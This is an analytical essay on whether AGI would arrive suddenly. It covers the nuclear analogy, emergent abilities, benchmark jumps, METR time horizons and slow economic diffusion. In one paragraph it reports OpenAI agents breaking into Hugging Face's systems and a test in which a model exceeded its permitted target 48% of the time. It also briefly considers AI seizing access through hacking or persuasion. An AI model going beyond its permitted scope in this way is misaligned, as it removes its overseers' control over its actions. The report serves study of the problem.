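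Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. They call a Manhattan Project for AGI misguided because its managers could never know whether they had reached the goal or how much more money they needed. The commission's two-part definition would leave managers with the same problem.

### The missing bottleneck

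The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on the plants that produced its uranium and plutonium. Any other country that wanted a bomb also needed one of these materials, so controlling them later became a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

AI has no close equivalent to the rare materials and complex plants that fission requires. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, contrasts these with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, similarly argues that if the United States wants to keep AGI from China, it needs a hard step that China cannot reproduce. The software that companies build around a model to help it carry out tasks seems unlikely to be that step.

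Advanced computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Several proposals for governing AI treat them much as nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium, because only a few companies can make them and training a leading model takes a great many. A shortage of chips can hold back AI development, but nobody can say how many AGI needs, whereas a physicist can say how much highly enriched uranium a given bomb design needs. The same chips also run ordinary chatbots.

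### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main distinction is between capability and power. They use "power" to mean the ability to change the surrounding world, and this depends on what people connect an AI system to and allow it to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes capabilities, such as proving unsolved mathematical theorems or writing very good novels, with forms of access, such as acting on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. A company could build a model that proves theorems and still refuse to let it order anything. So, according to the AI Snake Oil essay, there is no level of capability at which people must lose control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have good commercial reasons to supervise their systems, as the developers of self-driving cars have had, and they want regulators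 to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

Once someone sets off a nuclear weapon, the destruction follows from physics, but a very capable AI model on a computer with no outside connections can affect the world only through the people who read its answers.

But the essay leaves out military AI, the case that matters most to Aschenbrenner. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they will return to it later. Commercial incentives for caution may be weak in a war. An army that waits for a person to approve each decision could lose to one that does not, so a government might give AI a great deal of power soon after AI became able to use it. The essay therefore makes a better case against a sudden change in business than in warfare.

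### Claims that AGI has arrived

Reactions to the release of o3 in 2025 give some evidence of whether people would recognise AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, called the model a "jagged AGI" because its abilities were so uneven. Others thought it only slightly better than earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that each person was judging o3 by the tasks they knew best. In May 2025, o3 could compare products for a shopper fairly well, but no company had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task that most people find easy.

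OpenAI and Microsoft had a much larger stake in the definition of AGI, because a contract between them depended on it for years. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from the start of the partnership. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter had defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which left the two companies with no obvious way to settle a dispute.

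OpenAI and Microsoft tried at least two ways of making the clause workable. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. Sun, on jasmi.news, puts this a little above Apple's annual profits and about $20 billion below Saudi Aramco's. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first.

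Microsoft and OpenAI replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, and neither company is known to have said outright that the clause had ended. Willison infers that it had from the phrase about technology progress, and he notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion.

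The inference is reasonable, because the payments continue whatever OpenAI invents, including AGI. The contract first relied on a general definition of AGI, then on a profit figure, then on a panel, and finally on calendar dates. These changes fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AGI is a poor basis for practical decisions, but they don't prove it, because both companies had other reasons to bargain. OpenAI won the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors, and Microsoft stopped having to share its own revenue with OpenAI. Microsoft said it wanted greater predictability, which would be hard to get from a contract based on AGI.

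There is far more data on the dispute that followed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

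In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, reported results from two "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the games. Its standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With this harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress long records. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting and 99.9% at its best.

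ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected move counts to remain a clear difference between people and AI, because they show how much experience a player needs to understand a game. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called it the best model his organisation had ever tested.

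Even so, ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra still failed many of them that way.

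ARC Prize and OpenAI agreed that the model had improved greatly, and ARC Prize published both scores. Whether the improvement amounted to AGI remained in dispute. The gap between the two scores makes the question harder to settle, because the same model scored close to perfect or well short of it depending on the software around it. A definition of AGI would have to specify which score counts.

In 2025 Sun predicted on jasmi.news that a company would one day declare that it had built AGI, perhaps after doing well on a set of benchmarks. People would argue about it online, regulators would take another look, and the outside world would look much the same the next day. The dispute over Astra fits the first part of her prediction. But the claims about o3 and Astra test only whether people agree that AGI has arrived. If neither system is AGI, the fact that society didn't change overnight after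 their release is little evidence of what AGI would do.

### What follows if AGI is not a milestone?

A capability threshold can matter even if nobody notices when AI crosses it. When physicists in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942, the public didn't know and daily life went on as before, but the physicists' instruments showed that the reaction was sustaining itself. With AI, even the people who build a system might not realise what it can do until they have used it for some time.

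Sun compares AI to climate change, pointing out that the climate has several regional tipping points and that scientists cannot predict exactly where they lie. Many people nonetheless treat 1.5 degrees of warming as the point beyond which disaster becomes unavoidable. She therefore argues against waiting for one decisive moment, in the climate or in AI. But the same example shows that a threshold can be real even when its position is unknown.

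Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that people could identify AGI in retrospect, after seeing its effects. Their argument about definitions is a strong argument against making AGI the goal of a national project or the trigger for a law, because officials could not tell when to act, but it does not show that the effects of AI will be gradual. If a dangerous threshold might pass unnoticed, governments have more reason to prepare early.

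One of Toner's narrower milestones, such as the complete automation of AI research, might be easier to observe. She also suggests describing the expected results concretely, for example as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and that it might cause some sudden effects even if most adoption remained slow. They want early warning systems for it. They add that AI could meet a definition of AGI while far from improving itself, or the reverse, which is another reason to watch for self-improvement itself.

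Makrehchi proposes five signs that AI has stopped behaving like earlier technologies:

- Simple trends no longer predict how well new models perform.
- AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress.
- Changes overwhelm labour markets, schools and courts within months, where earlier changes gave them years to adapt.

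The second sign could give some warning, since a company might see it in its own laboratory, but the last would appear only once society was already changing. None of the five has a numerical threshold, so people could still disagree about whether one had occurred, but they would at least be debating evidence relevant to sudden change.

Another objection to the distinction between capability and power is that AI might take power nobody gave it. A system that is very good at finding software flaws could enter computers its owner never connected it to, and a very persuasive one could talk people into giving it more access. Greater capability would itself give such systems more power. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss power-seeking and superhuman persuasion at length in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and argue that people can keep control through how they design and supervise AI.

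OpenAI has measured something close to this. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without the public version's safeguards, which shows that telling a system what it may do is not always enough to limit what it does. Astra never went beyond its target. This suggests that a more capable model need not be less obedient, although OpenAI designed the test itself and good behaviour there does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

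Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the bomb, AI might still change society suddenly for unrelated reasons. Their own forecast relies on a comparison with electricity, computing and the internet, which is also a choice.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* gives a reason for comparing AI with electricity. If AGI is "intelligence on tap", it will be one ingredient in thousands of products, each of which also needs its own tools, equipment and knowledge of the business. Electricity worked in this way, and so do most technologies that armies use. A single secret project could not contain all those products. This argument is stronger than a simple resemblance because it identifies something that would slow AI down. But it assumes that people will have to supply the tools and the knowledge. An electric motor could not reorganise a factory, whereas Aschenbrenner expects AI to learn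 how an organisation works, as a new employee does. The electricity comparison depends largely on whether he is right.

Makrehchi does not choose a single precedent for AI. He compares it to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and to personal computers and the internet for the way it builds on earlier computing. He also examines past changes, from the invention of writing to the spread of the internet, and finds that none broke completely with what came before. In his view, societies absorbed each of them into new institutions.

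That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because institutions can survive a change in the long run even if it comes far too fast for them to adjust at the time. He counts the Black Death as an event that society absorbed, though it killed at least a third of Europe's population within a few years. He also counts nuclear weapons, on the grounds that ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties.

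### Other uses of the nuclear comparison

Many researchers compare AI with nuclear technology without claiming that AI will change society suddenly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early development of a powerful technology, international security, treaties and international institutions, and national safety rules.

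Critics of this research often object that the two technologies are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons have only one use. AI programs are harder to detect than nuclear plants, and private companies do much of the work on AI. Experts also disagree more about AI's dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics misunderstand the purpose of the comparison. Because the technologies differ, comparing them can teach researchers something useful, such as that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

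Some of the works borrow ideas about how rival states behave. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter one another from trying to dominate the world through superintelligence because each could attack the computing centres its rivals depended on. Other researchers modelled competition between AI developers using ideas from nuclear arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety could sometimes increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. But most of the scholars Hatz reviewed avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a particular weapon.

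Toby Ord cites the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before someone builds powerful AI. That plan works only if the leading team has time to spare, but Ord thinks that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos, and that rivals would be close behind.

Governments in the nuclear age also took ambitious proposals seriously. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the world's supply of nuclear material and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Some AI researchers have revived the idea of international control, and others have proposed "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under Chips for Peace, member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together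 restrict the supply of chips to non-members.

In one of the studies Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. In their account, the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty succeeded because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. They doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a similar agreement until those powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

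## Do AI capabilities improve gradually or in jumps?

Predictions of sudden change often begin with the claim that AI systems will become much more capable all at once. On single tasks, AI has sometimes gone from almost complete failure with one model to success with a larger one. Measures that combine many tasks have risen more steadily, although faster since 2024.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

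Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Their average error at this falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more computing power, but their skill at a particular task does not always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing while larger ones did far better. The paper calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted such an ability.

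Some AI abilities have improved sharply as models grew. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a flaw in its basic design. Google's PaLM, about three times as large, later beat chance without the design changes they had suggested. If useful abilities can appear without warning in this way, dangerous ones might too.

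Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the abilities that others had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for coming close. One rule gives a point only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

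Schaeffer and his co-authors then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers, giving partial credit for those that were nearly right. The same answers now showed steady improvement instead of a jump. The researchers also gave the smaller models many more problems and found that these models had been getting a few right all along, too few for a short test to detect. Finally, they used a stricter scoring method to make "emergent" abilities appear in image-processing systems, where they knew of no earlier reports of such abilities.

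Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that small models assigned a rising probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, because it did not explain why the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning suddenly became better than chance.

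### Getting 20 steps right

A simple calculation shows how smooth progress can look like a jump. Suppose an AI agent must complete 20 steps to finish a task, and a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of success is *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 70% | 0.08% |
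| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If an AI agent must get 20 steps in a row right to finish a task, it still fails almost every time when its accuracy on each step rises from 60% to 80%. A further rise of about the same size, to 99%, lets it finish about four tasks out of five. Anyone who recorded only finished tasks would see years of failure followed by rapid success.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can manage. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with a success rate of *s*. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of the task. Progress on short questions can therefore seem to level off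 while the length of task that a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate throughout a task and never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that real models can become less accurate on each turn as a task goes on. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers as they named one word after another. The best open model in one experiment was nearly perfect on the first word, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because its accuracy on each turn declined. Models made even more mistakes when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns.

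Models that reason before answering did not have this problem with earlier errors. V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could not complete even four steps in one go when it had to answer immediately, while R1, a version trained to reason first, completed more than 100. A new training method can therefore produce a large jump in a particular skill.

Partial credit is also a poor guide to some kinds of usefulness. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. An accountant would care about the exact answer, so for her the jump in finished tasks is real. Schaeffer and his co-authors' work is useful in practice because someone who measures the separate steps may see such a jump coming.

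### What later studies found

Some jumps remain even when researchers use scores that can rise by any amount. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models repeatedly during training. On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, the models improved sharply once their error at predicting text fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared when the researchers used one such score, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Berti and colleagues also describe experiments by Gu and others, who trained models on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies. The models abruptly began to learn the facts in the biographies once the model exceeded a certain size or the biographies exceeded a certain share of the mixture.

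Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides of the dispute. They trained hundreds of small models of each size to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in their training. Models of the same size differed only in random details such as their starting weights. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

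They found something similar in a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset part of the model in 80 different ways and retrained each version on a mixture of news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every version failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the versions split into a group that failed and a group that scored at least as well as guessing, and above 20% they all scored about as well as guessing or better.

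One model can show a real jump in ability even if the chance of success changes smoothly with model size. A company that trains a single large model sees only a success or a failure, and it may mistake a lucky result for evidence that the model has passed a size threshold. The researchers could afford to test this only on small models, so it is uncertain how much luck matters for the largest ones.

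Improvement looks smoother across many models. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed nearly 1,200 publicly available models on six benchmarks and more than 4,500 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The models came from many developers who used different training data, so averaging could hide a sharp change within one company's models. But the average matters more for the economy as a whole, which uses many skills and many models.

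### How often have other technologies jumped?

Earlier technologies give a rough idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages. It measured each jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. A gain that would have taken 100 years but took five therefore counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

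AI Impacts called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if the new record clearly broke with the trend. Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Ten events caused all of these discontinuities, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile.

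The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower than 12 in 38. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would leave 4 in 50.

Grace (2020) estimates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a technological trend has, on average, about a 0.1% chance each year of a large, robust discontinuity, or about 1% per decade. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the trends she studied. The yearly rate may be too low for AI, which makes more progress in a year than most technologies do. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at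 the previous rate.

Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other kinds of measure. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it lost money for years. Similarly, a very high score on one AI benchmark might be a jump in something few people need.

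Some jumps came from gradual progress on more than one measure. Aircraft slowly became faster and flew further after 1903, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they reached that range in 1919, they were already around four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted the jump. AI might produce similar jumps in tasks where it is already much faster than people but still makes too many mistakes.

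A jump can also signal faster progress to come. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### Is AI likely to be an exception?

AI Impacts has considered several reasons why AI might jump near human-level ability even though most technologies do not. One is that human brains are only a few times larger than those of apes and evolved quickly, yet people have built cities and spacecraft. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for those achievements, and that people may owe much of their success to language, which lets them share what they learn, rather than to individual intelligence.

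AI capabilities could also jump if intelligence depends on one simple method and somebody discovers it. AI Impacts points out that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things.

People also argue that a company could run a huge number of copies of the first AGI as soon as it existed. AI Impacts compares this to new audio player software, which can spread to many computers at once but usually replaces a program that was only slightly worse. Copying can make a jump in capabilities much more important, but something else has to cause the jump. AI companies have so far released new models every few months, so each model has usually replaced a fairly similar one.

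AI Impacts finds none of these arguments convincing but considers the question open. Its reply about copying is the most persuasive of the three, because anyone can check whether a new model's predecessor was nearly as good.

### Recent trends across many tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Epoch gave Astra a score of 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

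These scores show an acceleration in 2024 and fairly steady progress afterwards. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so Astra was close to the existing trend by this measure.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time horizon. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026.

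Time horizons also started to grow faster in 2024. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months, but METR's January table gave a doubling time of 89 days from 2024 onwards. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

METR could have missed a jump in AI capabilities in 2026 because its test is near the limit of what it can measure. METR warned that May that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the longest task takes a person only about 30 hours. METR might not be able to tell whether the next model could complete tasks twice as long as the last one could, or ten times as long.

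The post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the faster growth might be temporary because it came from companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of their computing budget, they cannot keep expanding it at the same rate. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years and then returned to the old pace of growth, they would be about ten times as long as the old trend predicted. AI would then stay about two years ahead of that trend.

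It is hard to tell from one model whether capabilities have jumped, as Mythos Preview shows. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch's version put it on trend. Those estimates also started from Anthropic's data, so the two results are not fully independent.

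Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was much larger. He projected that Mythos would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time and called this a key result to watch for. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for the same success rate was three hours. This is evidence against the larger jump that Todd had considered possible, although one measurement cannot rule out an acceleration.

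Naam also warns that progress on benchmarks may be faster than progress in real work. In OpenAI's data on its own research, models reached 80% success without human help only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that task length hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. OpenAI's research tasks differ from METR's test tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the models harder tasks as the models improved. Still, a long horizon on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can work alone for that long in an office or laboratory.

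AI could make a jump of great practical importance that would not meet AI Impacts' standard for a discontinuity, which requires at least ten years of progress at once. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress would multiply them by about a billion. A model that gained two years of progress at once would multiply the horizon by 64, from one hour to more than a full working week.

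### Benchmarks that rose very fast

The sharpest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar computer games. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness. Astra also scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own features, but that result is not comparable with the earlier scores.

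This was a jump in the ordinary sense of the word, but the test had existed for only six months, too short a time to establish a trend that Astra could break. Its designers had also built it from problems that existing models could not solve. Scores on such a test start near zero and can climb steeply once models learn the main skill it requires. Astra was near the trend on Epoch's index, which suggests that it improved far more on these games than on most other tasks. But the index could miss a new general ability if few of its benchmarks test for it.

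AI models have improved rapidly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, leaving the benchmark little room to measure further progress. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch later found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers and published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

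The two scores come from different sets, so the exact gain is uncertain. Corrected errors could explain only part of such a large rise, and models clearly became much better at these problems within 14 months. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. Scores will now level off however fast AI improves at mathematics, just as they stayed near zero while earlier models improved at easier problems.

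### When gradual progress has sudden effects

Smooth progress in AI could still affect many jobs at once, depending on how much their requirements differ. If jobs required time horizons between 1 and 1,000 hours, and AI could take over each job once it reached the required horizon, it would need about ten doublings to go from the first job to the last. That would take about 40 months if the horizon doubled every four months, about 29 months if it doubled every 89 days, and almost six years at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

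If each doubling let AI do the same number of additional jobs, it would become able to do about another tenth of the jobs every four months. Progress would be gradual, with no single model changing everything, but fast enough that AI could do all the jobs within about 40 months.

The result changes if the thresholds are bunched. Suppose 70% of the jobs need horizons between 100 and 200 hours. AI would reach few jobs in the first six or seven doublings, then most of them in the next doubling, which would take four months. Bunching can also be easy to overlook. If the jobs' requirements were spread evenly up to 1,000 hours, half of the jobs would need more than 500 hours, and AI would reach that half in the last doubling.

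Progress could also speed up. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, all ten would take about 18 months. The first five would take about 13 months and the last five fewer than 5. Todd reports that many people expect this kind of acceleration, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to work for several months. A reader of his post disagreed, arguing that a junior programmer who can complete tasks lasting several weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at running a project that lasts for years.

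The example uses horizons at a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for most employers. Under the formula for repeated steps, a model that has to succeed 99% of the time can handle tasks only about one sixty-ninth as long. Making up that difference would take about six more doublings, or two years at four months each. Real models may need longer. Under the formula, a model's horizon at 80% success should be about a third of its horizon at 50%, but Todd's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, are one hour at 80% and 14 hours at 50%.

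## Why does a new capability take years to change an economy?

Once an AI model can do a task in a test, a company still has to turn the model into a reliable product. Customers then have to learn to use it, reorganise their work around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Their critics expect capable AI to do much of this work itself.

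### From a working model to a changed workplace

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the history of computing to a ladder, where each rung is a method that lets programmers get a computer to do a new task with less effort. Large language models, for example, have made a translation program almost trivial to build. An AI at the top of the ladder would need no product development, but most products still need a lot. Social media companies use very general learning methods to choose what each user sees, yet the rest of their software can run to about a million lines of code.

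AI can now write some of that code. The AI Futures Project cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that AI was writing 30% of his company's code in 2025. But somebody has to know what the code should do, and staff have learned much of this from experience without anyone writing it down. Insurance claims handlers, for example, may know which odd-looking claims are usually genuine. Developers find out such things by putting an early version of a product to use and correcting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to repeat this in every industry, and sometimes in every organisation, because privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit what firms can share. OpenAI already sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they help farmers get personalised advice on pesticides.

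Making a system reliable can take much longer than building the first working version. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its lost games did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through their own experience, since better cars could drive in more places and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Booking travel is less dangerous than driving, but wrong bookings still make learning by trial and error expensive.

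After a company releases a reliable product, people still have to change their habits. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the first 100 million were curious people trying something new. They accept that the internet has removed one old delay, when households waited years for computers to become cheap enough to buy. They think this has probably sped up diffusion slightly, and has made it feel much faster because people must constantly decide whether to use each new feature.

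Firms that adopt AI may gain little until they reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor often find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the slow parts depend on regulators or other people. In a legal dispute, each side may use AI to produce more documents, which leaves both with more to read and the clients no better off.

Radiology shows how wrong a forecast based on capability can be. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In the talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan notes forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He knows of no specific skill that explains this, and suggests a job may be more than a set of separate tasks.

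Law and liability add further delay. A doctor is still responsible for her patient if the chatbot she relies on is wrong, so she has good reason to check the chatbot's advice, which uses up some of the time she saved. Medical devices need a regulator's approval, and new drugs need trials on people.

They conclude that sudden economic effects are implausible even if AI methods improve suddenly. They also point out that when machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. This second argument is weaker because it depends on people continuing to find such work. An AI that could do nearly everything people do, more cheaply, could take over the new tasks as well.

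### What factories had to rebuild

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric generators "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He was adapting the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Warren Devine, 1983) describes how one engine usually drove every machine in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. More belts ran between floors through holes in the ceilings, which also let fires spread. All the shafts turned all day, even when most machines were idle. If one broke, a room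 or even the whole factory might stop.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could use power from a dam some distance away, but little changed inside the building. For large factories without cheap water power, steam often remained the better choice.

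In the 1890s some factory owners began to use what engineers called "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in roughly 40 workshops, and managers could shut down one workshop without stopping the others. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six separate wings, which would have been hard to power from a single engine. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but this reduced production costs by less than 1%, because energy made up no more than about 3% of them.

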